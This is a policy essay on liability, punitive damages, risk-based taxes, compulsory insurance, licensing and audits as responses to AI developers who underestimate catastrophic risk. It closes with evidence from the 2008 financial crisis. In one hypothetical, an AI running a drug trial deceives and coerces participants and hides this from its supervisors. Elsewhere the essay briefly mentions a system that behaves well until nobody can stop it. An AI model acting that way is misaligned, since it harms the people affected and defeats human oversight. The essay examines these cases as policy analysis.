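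A negligence rule also does little to limit how many systems a developer releases. After spending the required $100 million on care, the developer pays for none of the remaining $100 million in expected harm to other people. It would go ahead with a release worth $150 million to it and nothing to anyone else, although the full cost is $200 million. Strict liability would stop a developer that estimates the risk accurately, but not one that understates it fourfold and so expects to pay $50 million for care and $50 million in damages.

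### Different kinds of optimism

A developer who underestimates the danger can still spend too much on precautions. Franzoni (2024), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, distinguishes optimism about the risk from optimism about precautions. Suppose a filter costs $60 million and actually reduces the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%, which makes it worth $50 million. A developer who thinks the filter reduces the chance from 0.8% to 0.1% values it at $70 million and buys it. The developer has overspent on safety despite underestimating the risk both with and without the filter. It makes a more serious mistake if it then releases the system because it believes the remaining risk is 0.1%, when it is 0.5%. An AI company with a large safety budget could be making the same mistake.

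Optimism can also be a response to not knowing the odds. In *Ambiguity and Accident Law* (Chakravarty and Kelsey, 2016), people have a best guess about a risk but don't fully trust it, so they give extra weight to the best or the worst outcome. Most people in experiments lean towards the worst, but leaning towards the best is most common with very unlikely losses, which include most catastrophes. Under the paper's formula, a developer who puts three-quarters of the weight on nothing going wrong will act exactly like one who thinks the risk is a quarter of its true size.

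Chakravarty and Kelsey extend a 2007 model by Joshua Teitelbaum, in which only the injurer's care affects the risk, to cases where victims can also protect themselves. They conclude that negligence is likely to work better than strict liability, because the injurer will take the required care unless he is very optimistic. They also propose a combined rule in which victims bear smaller losses and the injurer pays for larger ones, plus a fine. That rule relies on people giving too much weight to the worst outcome, so it is poorly suited to the confident founder.

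Luppi and Parisi (2013), in *Optimal Liability for Optimistic Tortfeasors*, study injurers who think they are better than average and can't see their own bias. They conclude that shielding such people from liability sometimes works best. This could be because potential victims who can't sue take more care themselves. That would help little against an AI catastrophe, since members of the public can do almost nothing to avoid one.

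### When neither side is clearly wrong

The fourfold damages in the care example depend on the court knowing the true risk, but Franzoni's argument for high damages doesn't. He assumes that the injurer and the victim hold different beliefs, that both beliefs are compatible with the evidence, and that no amount of reflection will make them agree. He then asks which rule they would choose jointly.

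When two people disagree about a risk, both can expect to gain if the more optimistic one agrees to bear it. Suppose the developer puts the chance of an accident at 1% and the public puts it at 4%. The developer then expects a promise to pay an extra $100 after an accident to cost it $1 on average, while the public values that promise at $4. If the public pays $2 for it, both expect to gain. Franzoni therefore recommends strict liability with damages above the actual harm when the injurer is the more optimistic party. He compares the extra money to a lottery ticket for the victim.

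The care example shows how large the perceived gains can be. Suppose the public estimates the risk accurately and the developer thinks it is a quarter as large. If damages rise from $10 billion to $40 billion, the developer increases its spending on care from $50 million to $100 million and thinks its total costs have risen from $100 million to $200 million. The public sees a 1% chance of receiving $30 billion more than it loses, which it values at $300 million. Any payment to the developer between $100 million and $300 million would therefore leave each side better off by its own estimate. A customer could make such a payment through a higher price, but a third party has no contract with the developer through which to pay.

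This reasoning uses Pareto efficiency, which counts a change as an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Each person judges the change by their own beliefs, so the court never has to decide who is right. But this standard can approve a change that rests on a mistake. For example, two people who are both sure of winning a lawsuit will both prefer a trial to a settlement, although at least one of them must be wrong. Franzoni therefore applies a stricter test that Gilboa and colleagues proposed in 2014. It also requires that there be some belief about the risk that, if both sides held it, would make the change good for both.

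Moving between negligence and ordinary strict liability passes this test. Very high damages can fail it, because they may lead the injurer to spend more on care than any belief could justify. Fourfold damages pass easily in the example, because the developer spends only $50 million more to avoid a $10 billion loss.

Chakravarty and Kelsey reach the opposite conclusion from Franzoni about optimistic injurers because they treat optimism differently. They think it distorts the injurer's choice, so they prefer a rule that still works when he is somewhat optimistic. Franzoni treats optimism as a legitimate opinion that lets the optimist bear the loss at the lowest cost. He is thinking partly of new AI products, which he believes consumers may reasonably be sceptical of. His approach suits an AI developer whose low estimate of the risk falls within the range the evidence allows, so it fits the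 mistaken-beliefs explanation poorly.

Franzoni assumes that lawmakers know what both sides believe and that neither side can misrepresent its beliefs. But if optimists had to pay higher damages, developers would have a reason to sound worried, just as they would under the belief-based tax that Guerreiro and colleagues considered. Victims will also value the prospect of damages only if they expect to be alive to collect them and expect the developer to have the money.

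### Damages that nobody can pay

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award, and the part it can't pay does not deter it. Under strict liability for a $10 billion accident, a developer that estimates the risk accurately but is worth only $2.5 billion compares the cost of care with a possible loss of $2.5 billion. If care doesn't use up its assets, it spends $50 million. The developer who has plenty of money but thinks the risk is a quarter of its true size also spends $50 million.

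Fourfold damages would correct the rich optimist's spending on safety but would make no difference to the poorer realist, who can't pay even the ordinary damages. When one developer has both problems, the effects multiply. A developer that is worth $2.5 billion and understates the risk fourfold spends $25 million on safety, and the chance of an accident is 4%.

Correcting optimism through damages therefore requires very large awards. The developer in the earlier worked example understated a $10 trillion risk twentyfold. A court would have to threaten damages of $200 trillion to make it account for the true expected harm, but the developer was worth only $100 billion.

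Negligence again works somewhat better. In the care example, a developer that estimates the risk accurately meets the $100 million standard as long as it has more than $2.5 billion to lose, even though the harm would be $10 billion. A developer that thinks the risk is half its true size meets the standard only if it has more than $5 billion to lose.

Shavell lists several ways to reduce the problem. The state can bar companies with too few assets from a dangerous activity, although this would also exclude some small firms whose work is worth the risk. It can also threaten prison, which frightens even people with little money to lose, but a developer who thinks a catastrophe is nearly impossible will see almost no chance of going to prison for one.

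Vicarious liability, under which one party pays for harm that another causes, can affect both misaligned incentives and mistaken beliefs. An employer pays for an employee's accidents partly because the employer has more money, and partly because the employer may know more about the danger. Making a large investor liable for harm caused by a start-up's AI system would put more money at stake and give a second party a reason to judge the risk. It would not help if the investor were as optimistic as the founder. Shavell also warns that adding defendants makes litigation more expensive.

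None of these measures can make anyone pay compensation for extinction. Weil calls such harms "practically non-compensable" because no court, victims or defendant would be left. He also includes smaller disasters, such as one that kills a million people, because the award would bankrupt the company and mostly go unpaid.

### Paying for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophes that could have happened but didn't. When an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests the outcome could easily have been much worse, the court would award punitive damages, beyond the victim's own loss.

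He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants and hides this from its human supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages are $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.

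The example ignores the chance that the system would have caused no visible trouble. If only one such deployment in ten leads to a lawsuit, a developer would pay an average of $200 million for creating $2 billion of expected harm. The award would have to be ten times larger, or $20 billion, to cover the full expected harm. Shavell recommends this kind of adjustment for polluters and others who often escape detection. Weil told AXRP that he would spread the charge for uninsurable risk across the cases that courts can compensate, which seems to imply something similar. But $20 billion is about the most insurance that Trout thought a company could buy, so the rarer near misses are, the sooner the judgment-proof problem returns.

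The deterrent effect of punitive damages also depends on the developer's own beliefs. Suppose the punitive award would be $20 billion and the evidence supports a 10% chance of a near miss, so the expected cost is $2 billion. A developer that puts the chance at 0.5%, twenty times too low, calculates an expected cost of only $100 million. If its estimate of the catastrophe risk is also twenty times too low and it expects the jury to share that estimate, it expects an award of only $1 billion, which lowers its expected cost to $5 million.

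Punitive damages may still work better on mistaken developers than ordinary liability would. A developer can respond to them without believing in the catastrophe itself, as long as it believes that its system might cause an embarrassing accident and that a jury might judge that accident harshly. It may also estimate the chance of a near miss more accurately, because near misses are more frequent. If the same developer underestimated that chance by only a factor of two, and expected the jury to be as worried as everybody else, it would take into account $1 billion of the $2 billion.

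Weil accepts that the scheme fails if a system is likely to behave well until it causes a catastrophe. The scheme could also fail if the cheapest ways of preventing small accidents do nothing to prevent large ones. For instance, a company might train its system to avoid the deceptions that lead to lawsuits without fixing the underlying fault.

American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to let punitive damages exceed ordinary damages by a large multiple. In Weil's example, punitive damages are 200 times ordinary damages. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules.

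Even a reformed liability law could make a developer pay only for its own accidents, not for making other developers' accidents more likely. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) describes a company that publishes details of its model and so helps its rivals catch up. The leading companies then hurry and take less care, and one of them causes a disaster. No court could realistically hold the company that published the details responsible.

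When Filan asked about developers who don't believe AI is dangerous, Weil conceded that liability alone would do little to restrain them, so he also wants compulsory insurance. He gave the example of Meta, where Yann LeCun then worked.

### Taxes that ignore care and taxes that reward it

A government collects a tax before any harm occurs, so the tax doesn't depend on a court surviving a catastrophe or on the developer being rich enough to pay for one. Shavell gives the example of a firm with $100,000 that has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of pollution damage. The firm could pay for only a tenth of the damage, but it could pay a tax equal to the expected harm, which is $10,000.

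Whether such a tax also makes the firm more careful depends on what the government taxes. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions a charge on the FLOPs a company uses, which are the individual arithmetic operations its computers perform. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on the use of AI models, based on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. These proposals are meant to save resources or deal with the economic effects of automation, so it isn't a flaw that they do little for safety, but it does make them poorly suited to reducing catastrophic risk.

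If a developer owes a $100 million tax for training a system of a certain size and spends $x million on care, its costs in millions are x + 100, which fall as x falls. The tax might persuade it to build a smaller system or none at all, but gives it no reason to spend money on care. It could even discourage safety testing that uses a lot of computing. Weil contrasts AI with carbon dioxide, since a ton of the gas does the same damage whoever emits it, while two AI systems of the same size can differ enormously in how dangerous they are. He would rather tax misalignment than AI in general.

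A risk-based tax equals the expected harm as estimated by the authority that sets it. In the care example, an authority with accurate information would charge a developer that spends x million dollars on care a tax of 10,000/x million dollars, so the tax falls as care increases. The developer minimizes its total cost, x + 10,000/x, by spending $100 million on care, whatever its own estimate of the risk.

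The table compares how much different developers would spend on care if each policy were the only one in force.

| Developer | Strict liability | Negligence with a $100 million standard | Flat charge | Risk-based tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and able to pay | $100 million | $100 million | The minimum | $100 million |
| Understates the risk ninefold but able to pay | $33 million | $33 million | The minimum | $100 million |
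| Accurate but worth $1.1 billion | $33 million | $33 million | The minimum | $100 million |
| Understates the risk ninefold and worth $1.1 billion | $11 million | $11 million | The minimum | $100 million |

The risk-based tax also makes the least worried developer less likely to release first, because every developer would owe the same amount for the same system.

All this depends on the authority's estimate, and Weil doubts that anyone can make a good one. He told AXRP that nobody can yet assess how risky a system is before its release, and that a government able to do so might simply decide whether to allow the release. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* also describes the probability and expected harm of an AI catastrophe as speculative, and warns that a tax on a poor proxy may burden useful work while leaving dangerous work untaxed.

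This is a strong objection to a precise tax, but a tax can still work better than liability if the authority's estimate of the risk is less wrong than the developer's. In the care example, an authority that understates the risk fourfold causes the same loss as a developer who does so under strict liability. An authority that overstates it fourfold makes developers spend $200 million, which also causes the same loss. The tax gives the better result if the authority is wrong by a factor of three and the developers by a factor of twenty, but liability is better if the authority knows less than the companies it taxes.

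Weil's own proposal needs a similar estimate. Ordinary strict liability has an advantage over a tax because a court can wait and measure actual harm. Punitive damages for a near miss lose part of that advantage because the jury has to estimate a catastrophe that never happened. Weil replies that the jury at least knows how the system failed, which the tax authority could not have known beforehand. This knowledge helps, but it is available only after the developer has taken the risk and something has visibly gone wrong.

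The authority must also be able to observe care to reward it. If it can count a company's safety tests but can't judge their quality, the company will run many cheap ones. If it can't observe care at all, it must charge everyone with a similar system the same tax.

### A reason to find out

So far, each developer's estimate of the risk has stayed fixed, but a developer who will have to pay for an accident has a reason to find out how likely it is. Shavell devoted a 1992 article to this incentive. He returns to it briefly in *Liability for Accidents*, where he warns that excusing companies for freak accidents would weaken their motive to learn about the risks.

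The care example gives this motive a dollar value. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that the risk is 1/x, as before, or 25 times smaller, and a test would show which. Without the test, the developer has to choose one level of care for both cases, and under strict liability it expects to pay about $144 million in care and damages. With the test, it can spend $100 million on care if the risk is 1/x and $20 million if it is lower, which reduces the expected total, including damages, to $120 million. The test is therefore worth $24 million to the developer. If it bore only 1% of the harm, the test would be worth $2.4 million to it, so it would turn down a $10 million test that it would buy under full liability.

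A false belief can persist because nobody has a reason to check it, and liability can give the developer one. This differs from how liability might weaken a motivated belief, because here the developer has no wish to deceive itself.

Liability gives a confident developer much less reason to investigate than a doubtful one, and it does little to make the confident one doubt its beliefs. If a developer thinks the more dangerous possibility has only a 1% chance of being true, the test is worth about $3 million to it even under full liability, so it would again refuse to pay $10 million.

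Under strict liability, a developer that discovers a danger owes nothing extra for having known about it. But if punitive damages require proof of recklessness, an internal report about the danger could be the victims' best evidence, so lawyers may advise the company not to commission one. Weil points out that strict liability also rewards a company for finding a safety measure that nobody has used before. A court that applies negligence may never require such a measure.

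Under a risk-based tax, a developer pays according to the authority's estimate of the risk, so it gains from any test that would lower the estimate and from withholding results that would raise it. Discovering a danger privately would not raise its tax. A government could keep liability alongside the tax to preserve the motive to learn, but it would have to deduct one from the other. If a developer that judged the risk accurately had to pay both in full, it would spend $141 million on care instead of $100 million, and might abandon systems worth releasing.

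## Policies that rely on someone else's estimate of the risk

A risk-based tax works on the confident founder because the authority's estimate of the risk determines what she owes. An insurer, a licensing official, an auditor or a group of rival developers could also supply the estimate. In practice, it matters whether the outsider can stop a release and whether the outsider would find out about a danger that the developer is hiding.

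### Compulsory insurance

Weil said on the AXRP podcast that he wants liability insurance to be compulsory for developers who don't believe in the danger, so that they have to convince an insurer as well as themselves that the risk is low. He expects insurers to be much more cautious than these developers because insurers lose money when they underestimate risks. An insurer can act on its own estimate by raising the premium, requiring precautions or refusing to sell coverage.

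Suppose a law requires $300 million of cover before a release. After talking to insurers, Trout expects cover of this size for AI catastrophes to cost about 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. Suppose the insurer quotes 10%, or $30 million, but will accept 6%, or $18 million, from a company that passes an outside security test costing $10 million. The confident founder puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, so she expects the insurer to pay out $300 on average. She thinks the test is a waste of time, but she buys it because it cuts her premium by $12 million. The sheltered company puts the chance at one in twenty and buys the test for the same reason.

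A $30 million premium would not stop a release worth $20 billion to the developer. Insurance would stop it only if the insurer refused cover and no other insurer offered it. If five insurers made independent estimates, the developer would buy from the least worried of them, and the winner's curse would reappear among insurers. Trout thinks experienced insurers protect themselves by charging more when a risk is uncertain. He would also bar developers from using captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because a captive would do little to correct the parent's optimism.

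Comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which the Institute for Law & AI published but did not endorse as its own view, argue that insurance probably won't work without liability behind it. If nobody can sue the developer, its liability insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to charge much. Insurance can also make a company less careful because someone else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. In the example, the sheltered company no longer has to pay the first $300 million of any damages. Unless the premium or the conditions depend on its conduct, it has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance.

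### The limits of cover

A company can buy at most roughly $10 billion to $20 billion of insurance, according to Weil's and Trout's figures. At $10 million per life, $10 billion would cover 1,000 deaths. In the earlier worked example, even $20 billion would cover only 0.2% of the harm, so the insurer's estimate of the risk would replace the developer's only for that small share.

No commercial insurance policy covers extinction. Trout argues that precautions against insurable disasters should also reduce the risk of extinction if the two risks are correlated. This seems reasonable when the danger comes from a weakness such as poor security, but less so when it comes from a system that behaves well until nobody can stop it. He has also suggested that the government could charge premiums for disasters too large for private insurers to cover, which would amount to a risk-based tax.

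Developers may not be able to buy even $1 billion of cover. Trout expects the market to fail much above $500 million. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that American state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Without a claims history, an insurer may refuse cover simply because it can't tell how dangerous a system is, in which case compulsory insurance could block safe systems as well as dangerous ones.

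Trout proposes requiring only the few leading developers to carry insurance, of perhaps $2 billion or more, against a short list of catastrophes. He would encourage them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they didn't, the government would force ordinary insurers to offer the coverage jointly.

### Whether insurers judge rare disasters better

Trout works for an insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a stake in the answer. He says it did not fund his research. He and two of its founders, Dattani and Kvist, also argue for insurance in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*.

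He argues that insurers estimate risks for a living and that the old ones have survived many disasters. Regulators also check that insurers could survive future ones. European insurers must hold enough capital to be 99.5% confident of surviving a year, so reasonably foreseeable events should bankrupt them only about once in 200 years. This forces them to study rare losses. A manager at an AI company who expects to change jobs in three years has less reason to study them.

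His main precedent is nuclear power. American utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, and in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to carry insurance and provided government support for larger losses. Insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects reactors and adjusts premiums based on the inspections. Its ratings tend to agree with the federal regulator's reports.

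Trout cites a 1981 study that calculated that insurers' premiums implied about one case of serious core damage in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The Rasmussen report, a government-commissioned study, had estimated one every 20,000 years. For 100 reactors, these rates would mean an accident every four years and every 200 years, respectively. A 1992 review of accident data found that the insurers' estimate had been more accurate.

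This is impressive, but the comparison may make the insurers look better at judging risk than they were. The Rasmussen report dates from 1975, while the study of premiums appeared two years after the Three Mile Island accident, so the premiums may already have reflected the accident. Premiums also have to cover expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty, so they can imply a higher risk than the insurer expects.

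The operators of Three Mile Island already had cover from American Nuclear Insurers, so insurance did not prevent that accident either. Afterwards, the industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and a mutual insurer that requires its customers to join the institute. The institute once got a utility's two top executives dismissed by telling the utility's board and the federal regulator about warnings the utility had ignored. Insurers, rival operators and a regulator with the power to revoke licences were all watching the same reactors, so it is hard to say how much of the later improvement was due to insurance.

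In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes a similar system for AI. Developers, however careful, would be liable for catastrophes and for events that could easily have become catastrophes. The law would cap their liability and require them to carry insurance. This would help correct for mistaken beliefs, because a developer who doubted that a catastrophe would ever happen would still have to pay a definite premium now.

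Insurers do much worse with dangers they haven't thought of. Before the attacks of September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. During the COVID-19 pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because they had models of epidemics, but companies that insured businesses against interruption had not foreseen long lockdowns. AI catastrophe is now a familiar idea, so insurers would at least try to assess it, though they might consider the wrong scenarios.

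### The experience of cyber insurance

The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff think insurance against computer attacks is a better guide to AI (*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, 2025). They recount that American officials hoped in 2012 that insurers would spread good security practices by offering discounts for them. Instead, most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. These insurers rely on questionnaires, which may show that a company encrypts its data but not whether it does so well. A company that improves its security therefore pays about the same as before.

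Better inspections are expensive and can drive customers to less demanding insurers. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to face the same pressure as cyber insurers, with even less data and less agreement about which safeguards work (*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, 2025). They add that a sudden rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised cyber insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

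Trout thinks cyber insurers have done better than this suggests. In 2017, despite two enormous attacks, they paid out only about 32% of their premium income. He attributes their later losses to the pandemic, which hardly anyone had foreseen. But if Schwarcz and Wolff have the dates right, the pandemic cannot explain a rise that began in 2019.

The two accounts of pricing are compatible, however, because insurers can collect enough money overall while barely distinguishing careful customers from careless ones. Trout accepts that AI insurers may also struggle to tell them apart, but argues that even a crude premium would discourage companies from deploying too many systems, and that insurers can still demand specific precautions. The crude premium would partly correct an optimist's decision about whether to release a system, but it would not make her more careful. An insurer with a few very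 large customers, as in the nuclear industry, would have more reason to inspect them properly than one competing for thousands of small firms.

Insurance works less well if the developer knows the risk and hides it, because an insurer that relies on questionnaires will charge that developer too little. Schwarcz and Wolff report that lawyers supplied by cyber insurers sometimes don't want investigators to record which safeguards were in place, in case people suing the company obtain the report. An insurer can therefore have its own reasons to leave a danger undocumented.

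### Licences, audits and embedded evaluators

Under licensing, a company needs an official's permission before it develops or releases certain AI systems. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give the winner's curse as one argument for rules of this kind. Because liability alone might let the least worried companies go furthest, they recommend requiring every developer of a sufficiently powerful model to take certain precautions, whatever it thinks of the danger.

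A regulator could also ask for a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The confident founder would have to explain how she arrived at her estimate of one in a million. Twenty safe releases would not be enough evidence, since that record is compatible with a risk of about 15% per release. If she had nothing better, the regulator could refuse permission without first changing her mind.

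The sheltered company could write a convincing safety case that leaves out its worst test result. To catch or deter this, the regulator would need to run its own tests, see internal records or impose heavy penalties for omissions. Evidence of the risk may also not exist. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the fear of being found negligent can discourage companies from investigating or documenting risks, and suggest that legislatures could require companies to do both.

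An independent auditor usually has less power than a licensing official. An auditor can report that a system is dangerous, but a developer who sincerely disagrees can go ahead unless the law attaches a ban or a penalty to a bad report. Audits may do more about hidden risks, because courts, customers and regulators can act on a published report. Illinois adopted independent audits in SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026.

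The way auditors are paid can undermine their work. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies must hire government-licensed private regulators. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection, and the companies observe its choice before deciding whether to develop AI safely.

As an invented example, suppose good detection costs $1 million per company, and the government pays the regulator $2 million for each unsafe company it catches. If every company behaves well when it faces a good regulator, that regulator catches nobody and loses $1 million per company. A lax regulator breaks even, so good ones disappear and companies become reckless again. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they turn out to have missed unsafe behaviour. With the same $2 million fee, a good regulator now makes $1 million per company, while a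 lax one loses the fee whenever the government discovers what it missed. This scheme depends on the government finding out, which may not happen before a catastrophe if the danger is rare.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for embedded outside evaluators and committed Anthropic to having them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company can see a worrying result when it appears, whereas an occasional auditor may see only what the company hands over. A sincerely mistaken developer might change its mind if an outsider pointed out a danger early enough.

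A voluntary pledge does not by itself give the evaluator power to stop a release. To restrain a developer that already knows the risk, she would need a veto or the right to warn a regulator or the public. She would also need protection from being removed by the developer for using either power. Even then, she might gradually adopt the opinions of the people she works with every day.

### Deciding together

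Developers could also give up the right to decide alone. Take five developers who, as in the earlier model of the unilateralist's curse, each have a 16% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one. Suppose they are equally likely to mistake a good project for a harmful one, and that their errors are independent. The results depend heavily on how many of them must approve:

| Rule | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Chance that a good project goes ahead |
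|---|---|---|
| Any one developer can decide | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| At least three must approve | 3% | 97% |
| All five must approve | 0.01% | 42% |

They could pool their estimates instead of voting. If individual estimates typically vary by a factor of ten, the geometric mean of five independent ones is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.8 in either direction, while the lowest of the five would on average understate the risk 15-fold. Pooling therefore removes most of the selection effect, but it can't remove an error that everyone shares.

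Trout points out that a mutual insurer would come close to letting developers vote on each other's conduct, because the developers it insures would elect its board. He thinks an insurance law could protect such cooperation, which competition law might otherwise make difficult. But rivals may vote against a release because they want time to catch up, or approve each other's releases as a favour. If all of them know the risk and would bear little of the harm, they might unanimously approve a release that is bad for everyone else. A vote or an average is useful only if the participants report honestly and care about the people who would suffer.

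### When the outsiders know less

All these policies could give the decision to someone who understands the technology less well than the developer. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect regulators to have much less information and technical skill than AI companies. Weil told AXRP that he doubts Congress knows better than OpenAI's staff. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer regulation to insurance, but concede that regulators face many of the same difficulties as insurers in choosing safeguards. Trout suggests that AI companies could lend engineers to a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators have done with their inspection body. The engineers would bring useful knowledge, but they might also share their employers' optimism about the risk.

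An outsider can know less than every developer and still estimate the risk more accurately than the developer most likely to go first. In the earlier example with independent errors, each developer's estimate had a standard deviation of a factor of ten. An unbiased outsider's estimate could have a standard deviation of a factor of 20 and still have a slightly smaller average squared error, in logarithms, than the estimate of the least worried of five developers. This advantage comes entirely from choosing the outsider without regard to her opinion. It would disappear if the developer could choose her, or if developers' estimates hardly differed.

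An outsider's estimate of the risk can't prevent mistakes that the outsider would also make. Weil gave the example of a system that looked safe on all the evidence anyone could have had and then killed everybody. He thinks no policy short of an outright ban would prevent that.

Outsiders can also be too cautious. In the worked example, the release would bring society $100 billion. If the evidence supported a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, the expected harm would be $50 billion, and a regulator who believed the chance was 2% would refuse the release and deprive society of an expected net gain of $50 billion. If the evidence supported a 2% chance, the expected harm would be $200 billion, and a developer who believed the chance was 0.1% would go ahead and cause an expected net loss of $100 billion. On these figures, a wrong release costs society twice as much as a wrong refusal, so a regulator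 that wrongly refused more than twice as often as developers wrongly went ahead would do more harm than good.

There are reasons to expect regulators and insurers to be too cautious. An official who approves a system that causes a disaster will probably be blamed, while nobody can name the patients whom a delayed system would have cured. An insurer would pay part of the cost of a disaster but receives none of the benefit to customers, and it charges extra for uncertainty. Bova and colleagues find that stronger incentives to catch unsafe companies often also slow down companies whose systems carry little risk. Regulators can also be too lenient if the companies they supervise gain too much influence over them.

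Adding outsiders makes excessive caution more likely if each has a veto. Suppose an insurer, a licensing official and an embedded evaluator could each block a release, and each had an independent 16% chance of mistaking a good project for a harmful one. Then only about 60% of good projects would go ahead.

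## Evidence from finance, spaceflight, submersibles and fossil fuels

Outside review helps most when the people in charge sincerely underestimate a danger. Researchers and official investigators have examined whether that was the problem in several earlier disasters. Their best evidence comes from what people did when they had little reason to pretend, such as when buying a house or writing a memo to a colleague.

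### The homes of people who packaged mortgages

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks bought home loans, pooled them and sold shares of the pools to investors, a business called securitisation. When house prices collapsed, the value of the pools collapsed too. The people who ran this business either knew a crash was coming and kept selling, or expected prices to hold.

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, used the employees' own home purchases to infer what they believed about the housing market. A trader may earn a bonus for selling a bad mortgage pool but not for overpaying for her own house, so her purchase should reflect her beliefs. They sampled 400 middle managers, mostly vice presidents and managing directors, from the attendance list of the industry's main conference in early 2006. They compared them with 400 stock analysts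 who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law. The analysts worked for similar firms and their incomes had also risen, which matters because a large bonus can tempt people to buy a house whatever they think of the market.

Managers who saw the crash coming should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least stopped buying more. Public records show no sign of either. The table gives the figures for 2005.

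| Transactions per 100 homeowners, 2005 | Securitisation managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

After adjustment for age and for owning several homes, the managers made about seven more such purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts. The gap with the lawyers was smaller and could have been due to chance. The managers were especially eager in Southern California, where the bubble was much bigger than in New York. Between 2000 and 2010, their housing investments earned 4.5 percentage points less than the analysts'. Managers at firms that sold the pools traded their own homes worse than managers at firms that bought the pools, the opposite of what we would expect if the sellers had known about the bubble.

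Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the managers had protected themselves in less obvious ways. The managers had borrowed about the same proportion of their homes' price as the analysts, and they showed no particular preference for states where a lender can't pursue a defaulting borrower's other assets. They did sell more homes in 2007 and 2008, but apparently because many had lost their jobs.

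This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the incentive diagnosis, in which Wall Street knew and didn't care, but it leaves a large gap. Owning a house is evidence of what someone thinks about house prices in general, not about loans to borrowers with poor credit. She could know that a particular pool of loans was bad while honestly expecting the market to keep rising. Lawsuits have uncovered emails in which people in the business called their own products garbage. An AI engineer could likewise hide a known fault in one product while being sincerely unworried about catastrophe.

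The records also omit the rest of each household's wealth, so some managers may have made unrecorded bets against housing through the stock market, although such bets are costly and track house prices poorly. The managers' mistaken beliefs may also have been reasonable, because the information available may not have been enough for anyone to identify the bubble. But Cheng and colleagues reported in a preliminary 2012 draft that property lawyers had done better with their homes than the managers, which suggests that some people could identify it. This comparison deserves less weight because the main text of the published article omits it.

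The study also cannot establish why the managers were unaware. They would have bought the same houses whether their optimism was an honest mistake or a motivated belief, formed because their pay rewarded optimism.

### What bank chiefs lost and what they had already taken

Share sales offer a similar test for people higher up, since a chief executive who expects a crash should sell. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied the heads of nearly a hundred American banks. On average, these executives held $61.5 million of their own bank's shares at the end of 2006 and lost $31.5 million on them over the next two years. The median loss was only $5.1 million, because a few huge holdings pulled up the average. More than three-quarters of the executives reported no sales. Fahlenbrach and Stulz looked for reported hedges, contracts that would have paid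 out if the shares fell, and found none.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz also found that banks did worse when their chief executives had more to lose. A one-standard-deviation increase in the money a chief executive stood to gain or lose with the share price was associated with returns 9.6 percentage points lower. Bigger cash bonuses and share options were not associated with worse results. They conclude that poor alignment between bank chief executives and shareholders can't be blamed for the crisis.

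In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) argue that executives' large losses in a bank's collapse do not show what they stood to gain beforehand. They studied Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008. Each bank's chief executive lost more than $900 million on paper, measured from the peak of the share price, and commentators had inferred from such losses that the executives must have failed to see the risk. A summary of the study, *Paid to Fail* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2010), presents "hubris and errors in judgment" and "flawed incentives" as the competing explanations.

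The top five executives at each bank had in fact been taking out cash for years:

| Top five executives, 2000–2008, in 2009 dollars | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from selling shares | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Value of what they still held after the collapse | $29 million | Nothing |
| Total | $1,462 million | $1,014 million |
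| Value of their holdings at the start | $798 million | $601 million |
| Net gain | $664 million | $413 million |

Nobody had to repay a bonus when the profits it was based on disappeared. On the same figures, the head of Lehman finished about $222 million ahead of where he started, but the head of Bear Stearns only about $28 million.

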